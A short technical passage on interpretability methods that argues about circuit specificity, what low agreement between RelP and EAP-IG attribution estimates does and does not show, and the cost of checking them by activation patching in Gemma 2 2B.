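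Even perfect estimates would not guarantee circuits specific to each task. Suppose patching four components changes the output by 10, 6, 1 and 0 on one task, and by 10, 6, 0 and 1 on another. A method that estimates every effect exactly will choose the first two components for both tasks, so the circuits are identical and the specificity gap is zero.

Low agreement between two estimates also does not show which is wrong. If RelP and EAP-IG had a correlation of 0.36 with each other, and one of them had a correlation of 0.95 with activation patching on the same components, the other's correlation with activation patching could be at most 0.63. The published figures come from different models, units and types of correlation, so this limit can't be applied to either method.

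Activation patching could settle the question for components. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 of them, so patching each one separately takes 234 forward passes per prompt pair. Patching every neuron would take about 240,000, but researchers could patch a sample of the neurons on which RelP and EAP-IG disagree.
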